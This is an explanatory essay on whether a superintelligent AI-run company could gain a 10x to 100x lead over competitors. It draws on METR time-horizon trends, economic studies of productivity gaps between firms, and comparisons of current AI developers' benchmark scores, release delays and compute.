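# Could a superintelligent company get 10 to 100 times ahead of its competitors?

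## What would a 10x lead by a superintelligent company mean?

A superintelligent company is a hypothetical AI-run company with a very large number of very capable AI agents that together far outperform any human organisation. In an AI-run company, agents do nearly all the work, including management. An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that works through a task of many steps without a person directing each one. The forecasting question is whether a superintelligent company could get 10 to 100 times ahead of its competitors, and what evidence would justify a number of that size.

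A 10x lead is hard to assess without knowing what is being measured. A company could have AI that completes harder tasks than a rival's, complete the same tasks at lower cost, or earn more from them. It could be ten times ahead on one of these measures and only slightly ahead on another.

### Three forms of superintelligence

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three ways in which a mind could be far beyond ours, which *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, summarises. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds that together far outperform any existing group across many fields. Adding minds or organising them better can improve it. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot, much as humans can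 do things that other animals cannot.

Today's corporations come closest to collective superintelligence. AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles on AI risk, gives the examples of designing every part of a smartphone and selling coffee in thousands of places at once, which no single person could do. But this works only when the job can be split into parts that one person can do. No number of programmers could write an operating system in one minute, and ten thousand average physicists probably would not have invented general relativity, as Einstein did. Bostrom reserves the term "collective superintelligence" for systems much more powerful than any present human group, so an ordinary corporation is at best a weak case.

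Corporations are also slow compared with the people in them. If someone steals chewing gum from a branch of the American retail chain Target, an employee can react at once, but only with one person's speed and intelligence. *Superintelligence 5* points out that any intelligence the company as a whole applies to shoplifting went into its procedures months or years earlier.

A tenfold increase means something different for each of the three forms. A person who thought and typed ten times as fast would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, whereas ten people searching at once would find it only a little sooner than one. It is unclear what ten times the quality would mean. A company of AI agents might have some of each advantage, so having ten times as many agents is different from having agents that are ten times as fast, and neither is the same as being ten times as good.

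### Five things a lead can measure

At least five quantities could stand behind the phrase "a 10x lead":

- Task difficulty: how hard a job the firm's AI can finish without help.
- Cost of a fixed task: what the firm spends to get one given job done to a given standard.
- Research speed: how quickly the firm reaches a given research result.
- Economic output: the value of what the firm produces in a year.
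- Market share or profit: how much of the market the firm holds, or what it keeps after costs.

Cost and research speed give the clearest ratios, because the money or time spent on the same job can be measured directly. One example is *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study by METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Participants had eight hours to make a fine-tuning script (a program that gives a finished model further training) run faster. METR randomly assigned them to work with one of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8x. The figure deserves little weight because it comes from one task in one pilot, but it is clear what it measures.

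If the lead is measured in economic output, the firm's size matters as well as the multiple. Commenters under KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a later post in the same reading group, debated an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that even this would leave the team with a modest fraction of total output. By the same arithmetic, a hundredfold rise would make a billion-dollar operation equivalent to a hundred-billion-dollar one, which would be a very large company but still a small part of the world economy.

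The size of a company's lead can vary widely with the measure used, as an invented example shows. Suppose firm A's agents can manage tasks ten times as long as firm B's agents can. Customers bring each firm 100 jobs a month, of which 80 are short enough for either firm, 16 are short enough only for A, and four are too long for both. A completes 96 jobs and B completes 80, so A leads tenfold in task length but only 1.2-fold in output. If every job brings in $1,000 and each firm spends $78,000 a month, A makes a profit of $18,000 and B makes $2,000, so A leads ninefold in profit.

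### Converting months into multiples

People usually describe a lead in AI as either a time lead or a capability ratio. A time lead is how long the follower needs to reach the leader's current level. A capability ratio is the leader's level divided by the follower's on a given measure at a given date. Converting one into the other requires a measure with a known growth rate. The best-known candidate is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

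METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, times them on self-contained tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful attempts as the length of each task. (Where it has no reliable human times, it uses expert estimates.) It then runs an AI agent six times on every task and fits a curve to the successes and failures. In the simple version that Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, take as their baseline, the curve is

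log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a human t minutes, α depends on the AI, and β sets how quickly success falls away as tasks get longer. At p = ½ the left side is zero, so the horizon is the t for which log₂ t = α/β.

An agent with a two-hour horizon may always succeed at some two-hour tasks and always fail at others, rather than having a 50% chance at each. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon also doesn't measure how long the agent works.

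*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that models' time horizons double about every 3.6 months. Horizons were about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. Those two figures alone would imply a doubling about every 4.2 months, though they come from different task sets.

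The conversion follows from one assumption, that the follower travels the same path as the leader τ months later. Write C(t) for the leader's level at time t. The follower's level is then C(t − τ), and the capability ratio is

R = C(t) / C(t − τ)

which is simply the factor by which the leader has grown over the last τ months. If the measure doubles every d months, then

R = 2^(τ/d), or, turned round, τ = d × log₂ R.

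A tenfold ratio takes 3.3 doublings and a hundredfold ratio takes 6.6. The table below shows how long that is for three doubling times. The shortest is the November figure. The other two are January estimates from METR (2026), which are 130.8 days (4.3 months) for models since 2023 and 196.5 days (6.5 months) for its whole series.

| Time lead | Ratio if horizons double every 3.6 months | Every 4.3 months | Every 6.5 months |
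|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2x | 1.2x | 1.1x |
| 3 months | 1.8x | 1.6x | 1.4x |
| 6 months | 3.2x | 2.6x | 1.9x |
| 12 months | 10x | 6.9x | 3.6x |
| 24 months | 102x | 48x | 13x |

At the current pace, a tenfold lead in time horizon is a lead of one year, and a hundredfold lead is two years. Expressing the lead in years lets us check such a claim against the actual lags between developers.

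The columns also show that the ratio between two firms can rise while the time between them stays the same. A twelve-month lead is a 3.6x lead at the slowest pace in the table and a 10x lead at the fastest. If growth became faster than exponential, a constant lag would produce an ever larger ratio. The ratio depends just as much on what is measured. If a firm's output grows by 20% a year, a twelve-month lead is a 1.2x lead in output.

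The doubling time is in an exponent, so small errors in it cause large errors in the estimated lead. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis to account for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Even a 10% change in either direction would move the 10x estimate for a one-year lead to between 8x and 13x, and the 102x estimate for a two-year lead to between 67x and 170x. The horizons could shift more, by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but an error that moves every model's horizon by the same factor doesn't affect the ratio between them.

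Comparing two models directly is less reliable. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) discusses METR's time-horizon estimates for two Anthropic models released two and a half months apart, about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The ratio is 2.4, while the formula with a 3.6-month doubling time would give 1.6. But the 95% interval for the newer model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Even if the five-hour estimate is exact, the true ratio could be between 1.1 and 13, and both models come from one company. A measured "10x" between two firms' latest models could easily be this kind of noise. This is a reason to prefer lags in months where they are available.

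The assumption of a shared path can fail too. A follower that can buy, copy or steal the leader's methods may reach the leader's current capability faster than the leader did, so its time lag would be shorter than the capability ratio suggests.

### Why a tenfold horizon is not tenfold productivity

A time horizon measures how hard a task an AI can complete, while productivity measures how much gets done with given inputs. METR counts solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems in a row as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not a thousand-hour task. A firm that rented ten times as many computers could solve ten times as many of these problems with no change in its horizon. If its horizon rose tenfold instead, the firm would gain nothing on the short jobs it could already finish, unless the new model was also faster or cheaper at them.

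Equal multiples of the time horizon may not be equal steps in difficulty. METR's curve assumes that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption and estimated the shape from data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They found the line nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, so going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold jumps. Outside that flat stretch the line was close to straight, so the problem may be smaller for today's horizons of many hours. Lewis (2026) argues more broadly in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI capability has units of constant size, in the way that a degree Celsius is always the same amount hotter. If Lewis is right, we can say that a model with ten times another's horizon is better, but not that it is ten times better.

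METR's tasks also differ from most paid work in three ways, which METR gives as reasons why AI with an eight-hour horizon would not automate all jobs. The people METR timed had little background in the project, which made them closer to new hires than to experienced employees. The tasks are nearly all software, machine learning and cybersecurity. A program can score them, whereas most jobs involve other people and have results that no program can grade. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in METR's November tests of judgement, staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

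The gap between tests and real work may be very wide. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared data that OpenAI and Google published on their internal AI use with horizons estimated from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI, a research group, builds from many benchmarks. At 80% success, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as the internal one at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google. A gap of that size would not by itself shrink anyone's lead, because dividing both firms' horizons by 33 leaves the ratio between them unchanged. But Naam also found that from June to October OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly than METR's trend would predict. If horizons on real work double more slowly, being a year ahead gives a company less than a 10x lead on that work. The direction of this result is more believable than its size, because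 the record covers only four months and Naam had to convert index scores into horizons.

Some jobs also require a minimum standard of work, which changes how much a lead is worth. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on Epoch AI's own work tasks. None met the standard Epoch sets for an employee, including the two at the top of its index. If a customer needs work of that standard without human help, two models that both fall short are worth the same, whatever the ratio of their horizons. Once only one of them meets the standard, the ratio of their value for that job has no upper limit. How much a lead in capability increases output therefore depends on the mix of jobs and on whatever else limits production.

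### Three expectations

Forecasts about such leads fall into three broad groups. The first holds that a single firm pulls away. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of this view, the "dominance doctrine", in which the first actor to build sufficiently advanced AI gains overwhelming power over all others because AI that does AI research compounds its lead. The second holds that rivals stay close because methods spread and followers catch up. The closest match in the same paper is the "replacement doctrine", in which AI takes over much human work, faster and more cheaply, without letting one actor prevail over the rest. The third holds that only a country or a bloc could pull away, because a single firm starts from too small a base. KatjaGrace made a similar point about the American atomic monopoly of 1945, saying that the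 United States, already a large fraction of the world, might have used it to dominate, but any small group would have found that hard.

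## How much do firms differ in productivity today?

Economists have measured how much rival firms already differ in the output they get from the same inputs. Those differences are a benchmark for judging how large a 10x lead would be.

Productivity is output divided by input, so it depends on which inputs we count. Labour productivity is output per worker or per hour worked. It is simple to calculate, but a factory that replaces half its staff with machines doubles its labour productivity even if the machines cost just as much. Total factor productivity (TFP) avoids this problem by dividing output by all the measured inputs together. Syverson (2010), in *What Determines Productivity?*, a survey of the field, gives a standard form:

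TFP = Y / (K^a × L^b × M^c)

Here Y is output, K is capital, L is labour and M is materials. Each exponent shows how strongly output responds to that input. If labour's exponent, b, is 0.3, 1% more labour gives about 0.3% more output. TFP is whatever the measured inputs don't explain, so it includes good management and better technology but also luck, unmeasured skill and data errors.

### Gaps within an industry

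Syverson measured productivity differences using 1977 data on American factories. Within a narrowly defined industry, the plant at the 90th percentile (more productive than 90% of plants) made on average 1.92 times as much from the same measured inputs as the plant at the 10th percentile. *Dispersion in Dispersion* (Cunningham, Foster and colleagues, 2021) reports that the gap in labour productivity was about fourfold.

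The newest official figures, in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *A Joint Project*, cover all 86 American manufacturing industries up to 2021. In the average industry that year, the plant at the 75th percentile produced 2.6 times as much per hour worked as the plant at the 25th, but only 1.7 times as much from the same combined inputs (total factor productivity, or TFP). In 1987 the ratios were 2.3 and 1.6, so the gaps have grown slowly. *Opening the Black Box* (Blackwood, Cunningham and colleagues, 2022) cites a TFP ratio of about 2.9 between the 90th and 10th percentiles, from the same statistical project.

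The top of the range matters most here because a superintelligent company would have to beat good competitors as well as bad ones. Cunningham and colleagues found that the TFP gap between the 90th and 99th percentiles was larger than the gap between the 25th and 75th. If the logarithm of TFP followed a bell curve, the first gap would be only about three-quarters the size of the second. Exceptionally productive plants are therefore more common than they would be under a bell curve, and the plant at the 99th percentile makes at least about five times as much from the same inputs as the one at the 10th (roughly 2.9 × 1.7). Some of the extreme values are probably errors in the records.

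Productivity gaps are wider in poorer countries. In *Misallocation and Manufacturing TFP in China and India*, Hsieh and Klenow (2008) used records of about 40,000 Indian plants a year, 100,000 to 200,000 Chinese firms and more than 160,000 American plants. After dropping the top and bottom 1%, they found 90th-to-10th percentile ratios of 5.0 in India, 4.9 in China and 3.3 in the United States. Their American ratio is higher than the other two American estimates partly because they measured value added, which is output minus the cost of materials. If two plants each buy $60 of materials, and one sells its output for $100 and the other for $120, the second has 1.2 times as much output but 1.5 times as much value added.

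These ratios also measure output by revenue, which can hide a lead in physical productivity. In Hsieh and Klenow's model, a more productive firm takes on more workers and machines and lowers its price until it earns the same revenue per dollar of inputs as other firms. Under their assumption about how readily customers switch between products, a firm with ten times the physical productivity would end up with 100 times the revenue and 100 times the inputs, so it would have no lead in revenue per unit of input. The model assumes that every firm is small compared with its industry, which would stop being true well before a firm grew that much. Obstacles to expansion keep real firms from growing enough to erase their lead in revenue terms, but the measured lead is still smaller than the physical one. Hsieh and Klenow estimate that the American gap between the 75th and 25th percentiles was 3.2x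 in physical productivity and 1.7x in revenue terms.

Among the broad averages, the gap is widest for labour productivity. According to the OECD's *Labour productivity patterns across firm sizes*, the most productive tenth of firms produce on average about seven times as much value added per worker as the least productive tenth in the same country and industry. The average covers manufacturing and most market services in 15 countries, nearly all European. Firm size explains little of the variation in productivity, since about 95% of the variation within an industry is between firms of similar size. This may not hold for firms whose workers are not human.

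### Why the gaps last

A productive plant tends to stay productive, though its advantage fades. Syverson reports that a plant whose TFP is 10% above average one year is typically about 6–8% above average the next. At that rate, the lead would halve in about one and a half to three years.

Management is one reason less productive firms don't catch up immediately. *What Drives Differences in Management?* (Brynjolfsson, Foster and colleagues, 2017), a survey of 32,000 American manufacturing plants, found that differences in management practices account for about a fifth of the spread in productivity, about the same share as research and development and twice the share of information technology. Workers' skills matter too. Blackwood and colleagues found that productivity varies more in industries where plants differ more in the skills and tasks of their workers. The plant-level data they used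 count every hour of work as the same input, so a plant with better engineers looks more productive even if it simply pays more for them.

*The best versus the rest*, an OECD paper, followed the most productive 5% of firms in each sector across 24 countries from the early 2000s and found that the others fell further behind. Differences in capital do not explain most of the widening gap, and higher markups account for less than a third of it even in services. The OECD suggests that new methods spread more slowly because firms need more know-how and supporting investment to use them. Much of what a good firm knows is tacit, meaning that its people can do it but nobody has written it down. In computing and information services, where one product can serve a world market, the top 2% also pulled away from the rest of the top 5%. The evidence that methods spread more slowly is indirect, but it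 suggests that an AI company might keep a lead longer than a factory would.

Unproductive firms can also survive because capital and workers are slow to move to more productive ones. Chinese state-owned plants had 41% lower revenue productivity than private domestic ones, which suggests that subsidies kept some of them in business. Hsieh and Klenow estimated that if China and India allocated capital and labour among plants as well as the United States does, manufacturing TFP would rise by 30–50% in China and 40–60% in India.

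### Why the gaps are not larger

Followers, unlike leaders, can use methods someone else has already worked out. They can copy a product, hire the people who made it, or buy the same machines from the same suppliers. *Laggard firms, technology diffusion and its structural and policy determinants* reports that young firms in the bottom 40% by productivity catch up faster than older ones, but that catch-up is slower in industries that depend heavily on digital technology and skills. Firms that fail to catch up are more likely to close, which removes some of the lowest productivity values from the data.

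Material costs also limit how far ahead the best firm can get. A carmaker cannot build a car from a tenth of the steel, and it buys steel from the same suppliers as its rivals at much the same price. If materials are half of a firm's costs and it cannot use less of them, then cutting all its other costs to zero would only double its output per dollar.

In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, the independent essayist Gwern Branwen argues that excellent corporations do not take over every market because they cannot copy themselves faithfully. Evolution needs variation, selection and replication, and corporations have only the first two, since they differ from one another and the worse ones go bankrupt. A new division may turn out nothing like its parent, and an acquired company keeps its old character. A corporation consists of particular people, so it cannot be copied exactly,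 whereas a copy of the game-playing program AlphaZero plays exactly as well as the original.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues' survey supports Branwen on this, since 40% of the variation in management practices was between plants of the same firm. A company that cannot get its own factories to adopt its best practices is unlikely to reproduce itself in another industry. Retail chains are a partial exception. *National Chains and Trends in Retail Productivity Dispersion* (Smith, Blackwood and colleagues, 2025) studied American stores from 1987 to 2017 and found that, with stores weighted by employment, the productivity gap in the middle of the range narrowed. The paper links this to the growth of chains whose stores have similar productivity. Apparently, a shop with standard shelves and procedures is easier to copy than a whole corporation.

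But the difficulty of copying a firm may not be the only obstacle to its growth. Cunningham and colleagues list others, including barriers to entry, the cost of expanding quickly, and profits that grow more slowly than the firm does. A firm that already serves the most eager customers has to cut its price or enter less suitable markets to keep growing. *What fully automated firms will look like* argues that AI-run companies could copy themselves, which would remove the obstacle Branwen describes but not the ones Cunningham and colleagues list.

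### Why revenue per employee misleads

Revenue per employee is easy to calculate, but as a measure of labour productivity it leaves out the computing an AI company buys in place of labour. Two hypothetical companies might each have $4 billion in annual revenue, one with 10,000 employees and the other with AI agents and 1,000 employees. The second company's revenue per employee would be ten times higher, however much it spent on computing.

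| | Conventional company | AI-run company |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.0 billion | $4.0 billion |
| Employees | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Payroll | $2.5 billion | $0.4 billion |
| Computing | $0.1 billion | $1.7 billion |
| Other inputs | $0.4 billion | $0.4 billion |
| Revenue per employee | $400,000 | $4 million |
| Revenue per dollar of inputs | $1.33 | $1.60 |

The AI-run company is ten times ahead per employee and 1.2 times ahead per dollar. The two ratios differ because

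revenue / employees = (revenue / inputs) × (inputs / employees)

and the AI-run company buys 8.3 times as much input for each person it employs. If it dismissed its last employee, its revenue per employee would be infinite, even if it was losing money.

The same thing happens on a smaller scale in American factories. The 2.6x gap in output per hour shrinks to 1.7x once other inputs are counted, partly because plants with the highest output per hour tend to use more machinery and materials.

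Revenue per dollar of inputs is a better measure, but it depends on accounting choices and prices. If $1 billion of the AI-run company's computing goes into training next year's model, one could count that as an investment instead of an input for this year. The company would then earn $2.67 per dollar, and its lead over the conventional company would double, with no change in what it does. Revenue also depends on prices, as Syverson warns, so a company that faces little competition can look efficient because it charges more. A fair comparison would need the company's spending on computing, separated into training and daily use, and a measure of output other than sales.

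### 10x and 100x on this scale

The normal gap between good and poor American plants is 2.9x. A tenfold lead is 3.4 times that gap, and a hundredfold lead is 34 times. But because ratios multiply, it is more informative to count how many normal gaps must be multiplied together to produce the lead. Two gaps of 2.9x make 8.4x, so a tenfold lead takes slightly more than two. In general, the number of gaps is log(lead) / log(normal gap).

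| Normal gap | Ratio | Gaps in a 10x lead | Gaps in a 100x lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| US plants, TFP, 75th vs 25th percentile (Bureau of Labor Statistics) | 1.7x | 4.3 | 8.7 |
| US plants, TFP, 90th vs 10th (Syverson) | 1.92x | 3.5 | 7.1 |
| US plants, TFP, 90th vs 10th (Blackwood and colleagues) | 2.9x | 2.2 | 4.3 |
| Indian plants, revenue TFP, 90th vs 10th (Hsieh and Klenow) | 5.0x | 1.4 | 2.9 |
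| Firms in 15 countries, value added per worker, top vs bottom tenth (OECD) | 7x | 1.2 | 2.4 |

A tenfold lead in output per worker over a weak competitor would be only a little larger than the OECD's average gap, and a company could achieve it largely by replacing staff with computers. A tenfold lead in TFP is a much stronger claim. If both firms paid the same prices for their inputs, the leader could make for $8 what costs its rival $80. A hundredfold lead would cut the leader's cost to 80 cents, and no gap in these studies is nearly that large.

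## How far apart are the leading AI developers now?

On public tests, the leading AI developers are weeks or months apart. At the current pace, a developer would have to be a year ahead to have a tenfold lead in time horizon. Anthropic and OpenAI are about level at the top, and the best model that anyone can download is around three months behind them. But outsiders can only test the models that developers let them use, and the developers may differ more in computing power than in the quality of their models.

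### Anthropic and OpenAI

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is useful for comparing developers because it can place models that took different tests on one scale. scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains the method. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a. The expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

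so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The steeper the slope, the more sharply the benchmark separates similar models. Epoch AI looks for the values that best fit all the scores at once.

This formula depends only on the difference between C and D, so adding 100 points to every model and every benchmark would change no prediction. Dividing one model's ECI by another's is therefore meaningless, but we can convert a gap in points into time using the rate at which scores rise. In July 2026, scaling01's trend line for OpenAI was rising by 14.3 points a year, or one point about every 25 days.

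In its November 11, 2026 newsletter, Epoch AI gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, then two days old, a record score of 174. The previous best was 169, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On OpenAI's trend, five points is about four months of progress. But OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra within days, and by November 17 Hong rated the two new models roughly equal at the top. OpenAI can hardly have made that much progress in a week, so it must have had most of the improvement already. Scores jump when developers release models, so the gap between two released models can be much larger than the gap between the companies.

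Which company is ahead also depends on the type of work. In an earlier Epoch analysis, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee found that GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall. GPT-6 Astra later had 169, probably because scores can shift as new results come in. It set a record of 170 in mathematics, but Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 in software engineering. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, found that GPT-6.2 Astra came first on their benchmark of 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and law, but did badly at software engineering.

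### How long a model stays first

GPT-4 led the ECI for about a year, until Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead then changed hands 17 times, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest stay, at just over three months.

A company can stay first for longer than any of its models, because sometimes the model that overtakes its leading model is also its own. By Epoch's scores, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro led from March 5, 2026 until OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro seven weeks later, on April 23. That model led until Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, so OpenAI was first for about three months. The news site ProPakistani reports that Fable 5 led by one point, 161 to 160, and was the first Anthropic model to lead in more than a year.

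At today's pace, a developer with a seven-week lead has a time horizon 1.4x as long as its competitor's, and one with a three-month lead has a time horizon 1.8x as long. A one-year lead like GPT-4's would now mean a 10x difference, but the difference was probably smaller for GPT-4 because time horizons seem to have been growing more slowly then.

### Open-weight models against closed ones

An open-weight model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are public, so anyone can download and run it. A closed model is available only through its developer or a partner. The lag between the two is the best-studied gap in AI, and its length depends on what counts as catching up.

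In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had lagged the best models of any kind by an average of four months between January 1 and May 28, compared with three months for the period from January 2023 to October 2025. For each day, Epoch took the open-weight model with the highest ECI and measured the time back to the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. To account for uncertainty in the scores, it resampled the benchmark results and refitted the index, and counted an open-weight model as having plausibly caught up with an older leader if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model to have the higher score outright, the average lag was six months.

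Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a different scale, the Progress Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. For each open-weight model, Raschka looked back to the first day that a publicly available closed model had matched its score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese start-up Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

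This does not show that the lag has shrunk since May. Epoch's figure is an average over five months, whereas Raschka's is for a single day, and a single-day lag grows by a day every day until the next release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4. The two indexes also use different tests. The lag is longer in some fields, such as cybersecurity, where Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) found a gap about twice as large as Raschka's.

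### Chinese and American developers

The best open-weight models are Chinese, so this comparison overlaps with the last one. scaling01 measured the gap when Moonshot announced an earlier model, Kimi K3, on July 16, 2026. Kimi K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind American models on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the ECI. Each range comes from the dates of the American models that scored just above and just below Kimi K3. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Intelligence Index. scaling01 considers the ECI a better measure of general capability because it accounts for how hard each benchmark is.

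All these lags measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. To estimate how long its lead will last, a company has to predict when a follower will reach its own current level. Using the ECI trend, scaling01 predicted that Chinese models would match Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its launch on April 7, 2026. The separate trends for Moonshot and Z.ai, another Chinese developer, implied a gap of a little under nine months.

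Moonshot may already have matched Mythos Preview with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which went on sale on October 23, six and a half months after Mythos Preview launched. scaling01 estimated that Mythos Preview was about level with Fable 5, and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than Fable 5 in Raschka's data. This is only weak evidence that the forecast was too long, because the comparison combines two indexes, and Kimi K3 looked much closer to the American models on one than on the other.

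The measured gap depends on the date as well as the index. Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that the model scored 55 on the Intelligence Index on its first day, ahead of Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra at 53 and three points behind Claude Opus 5.5. By December 4, after Anthropic and OpenAI had both released new models, the best closed models led it by 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Artificial Analysis also sometimes changes the tests in this index, which could explain part of the difference.

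Gaps within a country can be as large as gaps between countries. Amazon's Ergo came out four weeks after Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights and was still about three months further behind the leading models, even though Amazon is one of the richest companies in the world.

Chinese developers also charge less. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs $2 per million tokens (short pieces of text) that it reads and $10 per million that it writes, according to Willison. Fable 5.2 costs four times as much, at $8 and $40, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The difference in cost per task may be smaller, since scaling01 found that Kimi K3 reasoned less efficiently than American models. For jobs that both models can do, the company with the weaker model may still have lower costs.

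### The lags as ratios

The table converts these lags into ratios at the current doubling time of 3.6 months.

| Comparison | Lag | Ratio in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 behind American models, July, Intelligence Index | 1.2–1.6 months | 1.3x–1.4x |
| Median stay in first place, ECI | 7 weeks | 1.4x |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro behind closed models, December, Progress Index | 3.1 months | 1.8x |
| Open-weight behind closed models, January to May average, ECI | 4 months | 2.2x |
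| Kimi K3 behind American models, July, ECI | 4.4–5.3 months | 2.3x–2.8x |
| Amazon Ergo behind closed models, December, Progress Index | 5.8 months | 3.1x |
| Open-weight behind closed models in cybersecurity, October | 6–7 months | 3.2x–3.8x |
| Forecast for Chinese models to match Mythos Preview, ECI | 11 months | 8.3x |

Every measured lag comes out below 4x. Only the forecast comes near 10x, and Moonshot's progress since then suggests that it was too long.

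These ratios assume that capability doubles at the same rate in every field. The 3.6-month doubling time comes largely from software tasks, and progress in cybersecurity or law could be faster or slower. If time horizons in cybersecurity doubled every 6.5 months, a seven-month lag would mean a ratio of 2.1x instead of 3.8x. They also assume that a model three months behind on an index is three months behind in time horizon.

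### What public scores leave out

Developers use their models before they release them. If both companies do this, the true lag between them is

true lag = public lag + leader's delay − follower's delay

where each delay is the time between having a model and releasing it. If both hold their models back for equally long, the public lag is correct.

The history of Claude Mythos Preview gives a rough idea of how long the leader can delay a public release. Anthropic's staff had access from February 24, 2026, although scaling01 warns that this may not have been the final version. Anthropic launched it for selected organisations six weeks later, on April 7. The public had to wait until June 9, about three and a half months after staff got access, for Fable 5, which Anthropic described as a model of the same class. If Moonshot holds nothing back, adding this delay to Kimi K3.1 Pro's three-month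 lag makes the total gap 6.5 months, or a ratio of 3.5x. The leader would have to hold its models back about nine months longer than the follower does for the ratio to reach 10x.

Public rankings can have the wrong company in first place. OpenAI led the ECI from April 7 to June 9, but Anthropic was probably already ahead, because scaling01 estimated Mythos Preview's score at 161, with a range of 158 to 166, while OpenAI's best model was at about 160. Mythos Preview may be an unusual case, because Anthropic restricted it over its hacking ability.

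Some restrictions continue after release. Anthropic sells one underlying model as Fable, which has safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and as Mythos, which organisations can apply to use for legitimate work in those fields. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that independent evaluators could not test Mythos 5 because it was not public. When Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5, about 8% of the tasks in its index went to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 instead. A developer that uses its own model without such safeguards could therefore be further ahead than its public score suggests.

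Benchmarks also stop measuring a lead once the best models get nearly everything right. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scoring 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning. A far better model could beat the first score by only two percentage points. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that each benchmark suits only the models of a particular era, so no single set can compare models across several years. The ECI addresses this by linking old benchmarks to new ones, but this works only while some of the new ones are too hard for the best models.

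Public benchmarks can also make followers look closer to the leaders than they are. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed models on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to public ones. Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks the company published results for. But on FrontierMath, whose problems are mostly secret, Kimi K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old.

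### Compute

A developer with the same model as its rival but ten times as many chips can run ten times as many agents. A lead in compute, or computing power, can therefore be much larger than a lead in models. Gaps of 10x to 100x already exist in the compute used to train individual models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 took 11 times as much compute to train as Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and that xAI's Grok 4 took 86 times as much as Kimi K2.5. Epoch labels its figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative.

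Those large gaps produced only a small lead in capability. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came out in January 2026 with an ECI of 148. Grok 4 had scored 147 six and a half months earlier, and GPT-5 had scored 150 about a month after Grok 4. Moonshot reached a similar score roughly half a year later with a small fraction of the compute. Followers can do this partly because they learn from existing models.

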